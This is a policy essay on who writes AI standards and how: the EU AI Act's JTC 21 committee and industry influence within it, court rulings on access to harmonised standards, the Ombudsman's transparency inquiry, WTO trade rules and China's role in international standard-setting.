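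When tests go out of date within months, a better method is to keep the legal duty fixed and put the details in a list that can be updated. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and in 2021 it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws on it, normally within two weeks for newly discovered ones. CISA can add a flaw to the list without rewriting the order. An AI standard could likewise require developers to test their models against a current list of attacks maintained by a government institute. Developers would have less certainty, since a model that passed one month could fail the next. The institute would also have to keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them, and an independent reviewer would need to check that the secret tests were fair.

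### Principles first, rules later

Jonas Schuett and colleagues propose a different sequence for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They would start with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, have regulators closely oversee how developers comply, and probably make the requirements more specific over time. Their argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. A legislature that wrote a detailed test into law today might lock in a bad one.

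This approach avoids waiting for a committee, because a principle can apply at once. Its main drawback is uncertainty. Suppose the law requires a developer to prevent its model from giving "meaningful help" with biological weapons, and the model makes novices 40% more successful at a substitute task. The developer cannot know whether it has complied until an official decides. The official needs enough expertise to judge the evidence, which is why Schuett and colleagues also want governments to urgently build up their regulators. A weak regulator would probably accept whatever the developer proposed, and the principle would achieve little more than SB 53 does.

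Accountability depends on whether officials publish their decisions. If the regulator explains why 40% was too much for one model, other developers can use that decision as guidance and critics can dispute it. Once the regulator has decided several similar cases the same way, it can make that decision a rule. Private negotiations, like those over Anthropic's models in June 2026, give later developers no precedent to follow.

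For hiring software, it may be best to set a limit before the standards are complete. Testers can already check the software for some kinds of discrimination, so officials could set a provisional limit now and revise it as records accumulate. Waiting for a complete set of standards on data, bias and accuracy delays even the parts that people already know how to check.

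## Who writes the standards, and to whom do they answer?

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, writes most of the detail in the AI Act's harmonised standards. Nobody elects its members, and many of them work for companies that will have to follow the standards. They know far more about software than most legislators, but some of their decisions affect anyone who applies for a job or a loan.

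### How a clause gets into a standard

Suppose an expert wants the standard on bias to require providers of hiring software to investigate if the software's selection rates for men and women differ by more than 20%. The engineering group, one of JTC 21's five working groups, is drafting this standard. Work often begins with an open call for contributions. Companies submit their own internal policies at this stage, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years. Shrishak was speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). The closer the standard is to what a company already does, the less it costs the company to comply.

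Experts in the working group speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. They decide by consensus, which in standards work means that nobody important keeps up a serious objection. The convenor, who chairs the group, judges whether they have reached consensus. If several companies resist the 20% clause, it may survive only as advice that providers "should consider" investigating.

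The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without joining it, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), although some countries stop taking comments early. Commission officials told the committee in November 2025 that, before this stage, they would check every standard they had requested. At the time, the experts on risk management were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in their draft.

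After the committee has dealt with the comments, national standards bodies hold a formal vote, in which larger countries' votes count for more. An expert who lost the argument in the working group can still try to persuade a national committee to vote against the draft. But the shortcut CEN and CENELEC adopted for the delayed AI standards may remove this vote. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several AI standards projects objected to letting a small group finish the drafts. CEN-CENELEC answered that the working groups would still see each draft and could make final comments.

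### What it costs to take part

A company normally pays a membership fee to its national standards body and then asks to join the national delegation. A company with offices in ten countries can join ten national bodies. Experts usually pay for their own travel. One non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

The fee is seldom the main expense. Over three years, an employer would pay about €94,000 for an expert to spend 138 working days on JTC 21, at €600 a day, and travel to nine meetings, at €1,200 each. That is a negligible sum for Microsoft. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, receives an average EU grant of €366,000 a year for its standards work on all subjects, and one such expert would use about a twelfth of it each year.

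ETUC is one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent workers, consumers, small firms and the environment in standard-setting. They can't vote, but they can join the discussions and do have some influence. According to the European Commission, the small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the standard on risk management.

### Do companies dominate the committee?

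CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It found 143 people who said on LinkedIn that they were members, or whom colleagues or conference websites described as members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
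| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the members the researchers found. The researchers could not confirm every membership, but they saw no reason to expect bias in who lists it online. One clear reason is that consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee. The sample was also incomplete, since the committee had more than 200 members. If it had exactly 200, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39% to 68% of it, depending on who the 57 members they didn't find were.

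In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission accepted that industry was in the majority, calling this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, according to a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which a trade unionist chairs.

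Both results could be right if consultants described themselves as independents. Without the consultancies, the industry share in the first count falls from 55% to 38%. Outsiders can't check this explanation, because the survey results are on a platform that only participants can open. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 has the widest participation ever seen in European AI standardisation. That may well be true even if companies remain the largest group.

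Counting members is a poor way to measure influence. An official on a national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert recalled an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who all turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader must present the national committee's agreed position. Civil society is often almost absent from those committees. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in CEN and CENELEC, it had two of the 89 members.

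A large industry presence has led to weak standards before, though it doesn't prove that a standard is weak. EU law limits the tar in cigarette smoke and relies on ISO methods to measure it. In 2001 Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used tobacco companies' internal documents to show how the industry had dominated the ISO committee responsible for those methods. The testing machine leaves the filter's tiny ventilation holes open, but smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips. When a Dutch government laboratory taped the holes shut, the tar readings at least doubled.

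### When a private text becomes law

The EU's top court first had to decide what harmonised standards are in a case about a cracked building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre on crushed rock that contained pyrite, a mineral that can make rock swell. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish version of a European harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret that standard.

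In 2016 the EU court ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, monitors the work and publishes the reference that gives it legal effect. The judges also ruled that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock in dispute was fit for sale under Irish contract law. By the same reasoning, a dispute over a clause in EN 18286 could reach the EU court.

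If a standard is law, people ought to be able to read it without buying it. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' sales. In 2024 the court overturned the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, so it does not automatically give people the right to republish them.

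In the United States, a federal agency may incorporate a private standard into its rules if the text is "reasonably available" to the people affected, who may have to pay for it. Three standards bodies, including ASTM, sued Public.Resource.Org for posting such standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that posting them non-commercially was fair use. Like the EU judgment, this ruling helps the public read standards used in law, but it only protects a charity that publishes them, whereas the EU judgment obliges a public authority to provide them.

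American courts also limit how far Congress can delegate regulation to private organisations. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates how much money the scheme needs, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final say. The company's figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. Under the toy safety law, ASTM's revisions likewise become binding unless the regulator rejects them, so that law would probably survive a similar challenge.

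Free access threatens the standards bodies' income, because they sell their standards. If 5,000 firms would each have paid €200 for EN 18286, making it free would cost the bodies €1 million in sales. The EU could replace that income, which would be much less than firms will spend on following the standard.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Neither EU judgment settled whether the public may see how a standard was made. In July 2025 the campaigners who had counted JTC 21's members complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

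In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier. But it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission also said it had no record of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

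The campaigners had asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI. That is true of a ban on conflicts, but publishing the experts' employers and clients would exclude nobody, and it would not reduce sales of the finished standard. The Commission itself needs this information, because officials who don't know that seven experts share an employer may mistake their agreement for consensus.

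The point about drafts is stronger in law than in practice. By the time the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the experts have made the important choices, and changing them means revising the standard or persuading the Commission to restrict it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

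The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office made the request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

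The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, but legislators could, because they will soon decide what replaces the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation. They could deny the presumption of conformity to any standard whose drafters had not disclosed their employers and clients.

### Technical choices and political ones

Disclosure would show who made a decision, but not whether they were the right people to make it. In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do much of the AI Act's real rule-making. These bodies had little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament could not veto their work. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) also doubted that standards bodies had the expertise or legitimacy to interpret such rights.

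A passport gate that compares travellers' faces with their photographs can be set to be strict or lenient. If a million people use it, 100 of them impostors, a strict setting might stop 10,000 genuine travellers and let five impostors through, while a lenient one might stop 1,000 and let 20 through. Engineers can measure these errors, but the measurements can't show whether catching 15 more impostors is worth stopping 9,000 more genuine travellers. The choice is even harder if most of those 9,000 have dark skin.

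The usual reply is that elected legislators have already set the goals, and the committee only works out how to reach them. Officials then check the result. If the Parliament or a member state thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, it can object formally, and the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

These checks have had some effect. According to an expert who sits on both the European and the international AI committees, American and other large technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's standard on quality management. The expert said the standard's concept of risk would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, though the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

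The reply works less well when the law's goal is vague. Either setting of the passport gate might have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so officials could not reject one of them by reading the Act more carefully. The Commission's own checklist makes this harder, because under it a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and also leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 would arguably be interpreting the law if it chose a limit of 20% for differences between men and women, but letting each provider choose the limit would leave plenty of room for arbitrary choices.

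*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes that standards should not define fundamental rights or ethical values. That would keep the committee out of politics, but unless someone else set the limits, providers would set their own. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw offer a better answer in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, where they argue that the Commission should take charge of rules that attract serious political disagreement and issue them as common specifications.

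Companies would then lobby the Commission instead, but its senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists, and governments vote on the specifications. The Commission could set only the contested limits and leave JTC 21 to decide how to measure them. In February 2026, however, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

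### What the WTO asks of governments

International trade law also limits governments' freedom to write their own technical rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base such rules on international standards where relevant ones exist. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as protecting people's safety. The agreement's code of practice sets out much the same rule for standards bodies, including CEN and CENELEC.

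Shared standards make trade cheaper. If 20 countries each require a different test of hiring software, at €100,000 a test, a firm must spend €2 million to sell in all of them, compared with €100,000 for one shared test. Shared standards also make it harder for a government to pass off protectionism as safety.

The EU encountered this drawback in 2002, in a dispute over sardines. Its law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European and nearby waters. An international food standard also allowed the name for other species if sellers added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported a Pacific species, challenged the EU's rule at the WTO and won. The judges held that Peru had to show that the international standard would achieve the EU's aims, and that it had done so.

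A country that challenged the AI Act for departing from ISO/IEC 42001 would have a harder time, because it would have to show that a standard built around risks to the organisation adequately protects the public. A future international standard that covered people's rights but required little might be more awkward for the EU. It is also unclear how far the agreement applies to software, because it covers goods, and many AI products are provided as online services. Since 2019 the WTO has not had enough judges to hear appeals, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

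Agreements with ISO and IEC commit European standards bodies to give priority to international work that meets European needs. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. Civil society groups are even scarcer in international standards bodies than in European ones, and an expert who has worked in the international bodies said that industry lobbying often turned requirements into recommendations. A European committee that starts from such a text has to argue for each requirement it wants to restore.

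### China's influence

China's government treats international standards as a goal of industrial policy. In 2024 its industry ministry and other agencies called for Chinese participation in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. In early 2025 a vice president in Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and people from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

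A country that chairs a committee can influence its agenda but can't control the result. Each country has one vote, and a draft normally needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. If 30 countries vote, China needs 19 others to pass a draft, and any eight can block it. In JTC 21 itself, the campaigners found four people from Huawei, while nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives came from American firms. On those figures, European legislators have more reason to worry about American than Chinese influence on the AI Act's standards.

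Chinese companies may have more effect through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards there for facial recognition and video surveillance. Governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the agency's standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. If a standard specified how police cameras should store and share images of faces, but not when the police may search them, a country that adopted it could install the cameras without limiting those searches.

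Other governments could send experts to propose those safeguards, but they would have to pay for people who do not work for the companies selling the cameras. The EU's four funded organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC's work on AI. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for European consumer groups, said that joining the ISO and IEC work would require those groups to double their resources.
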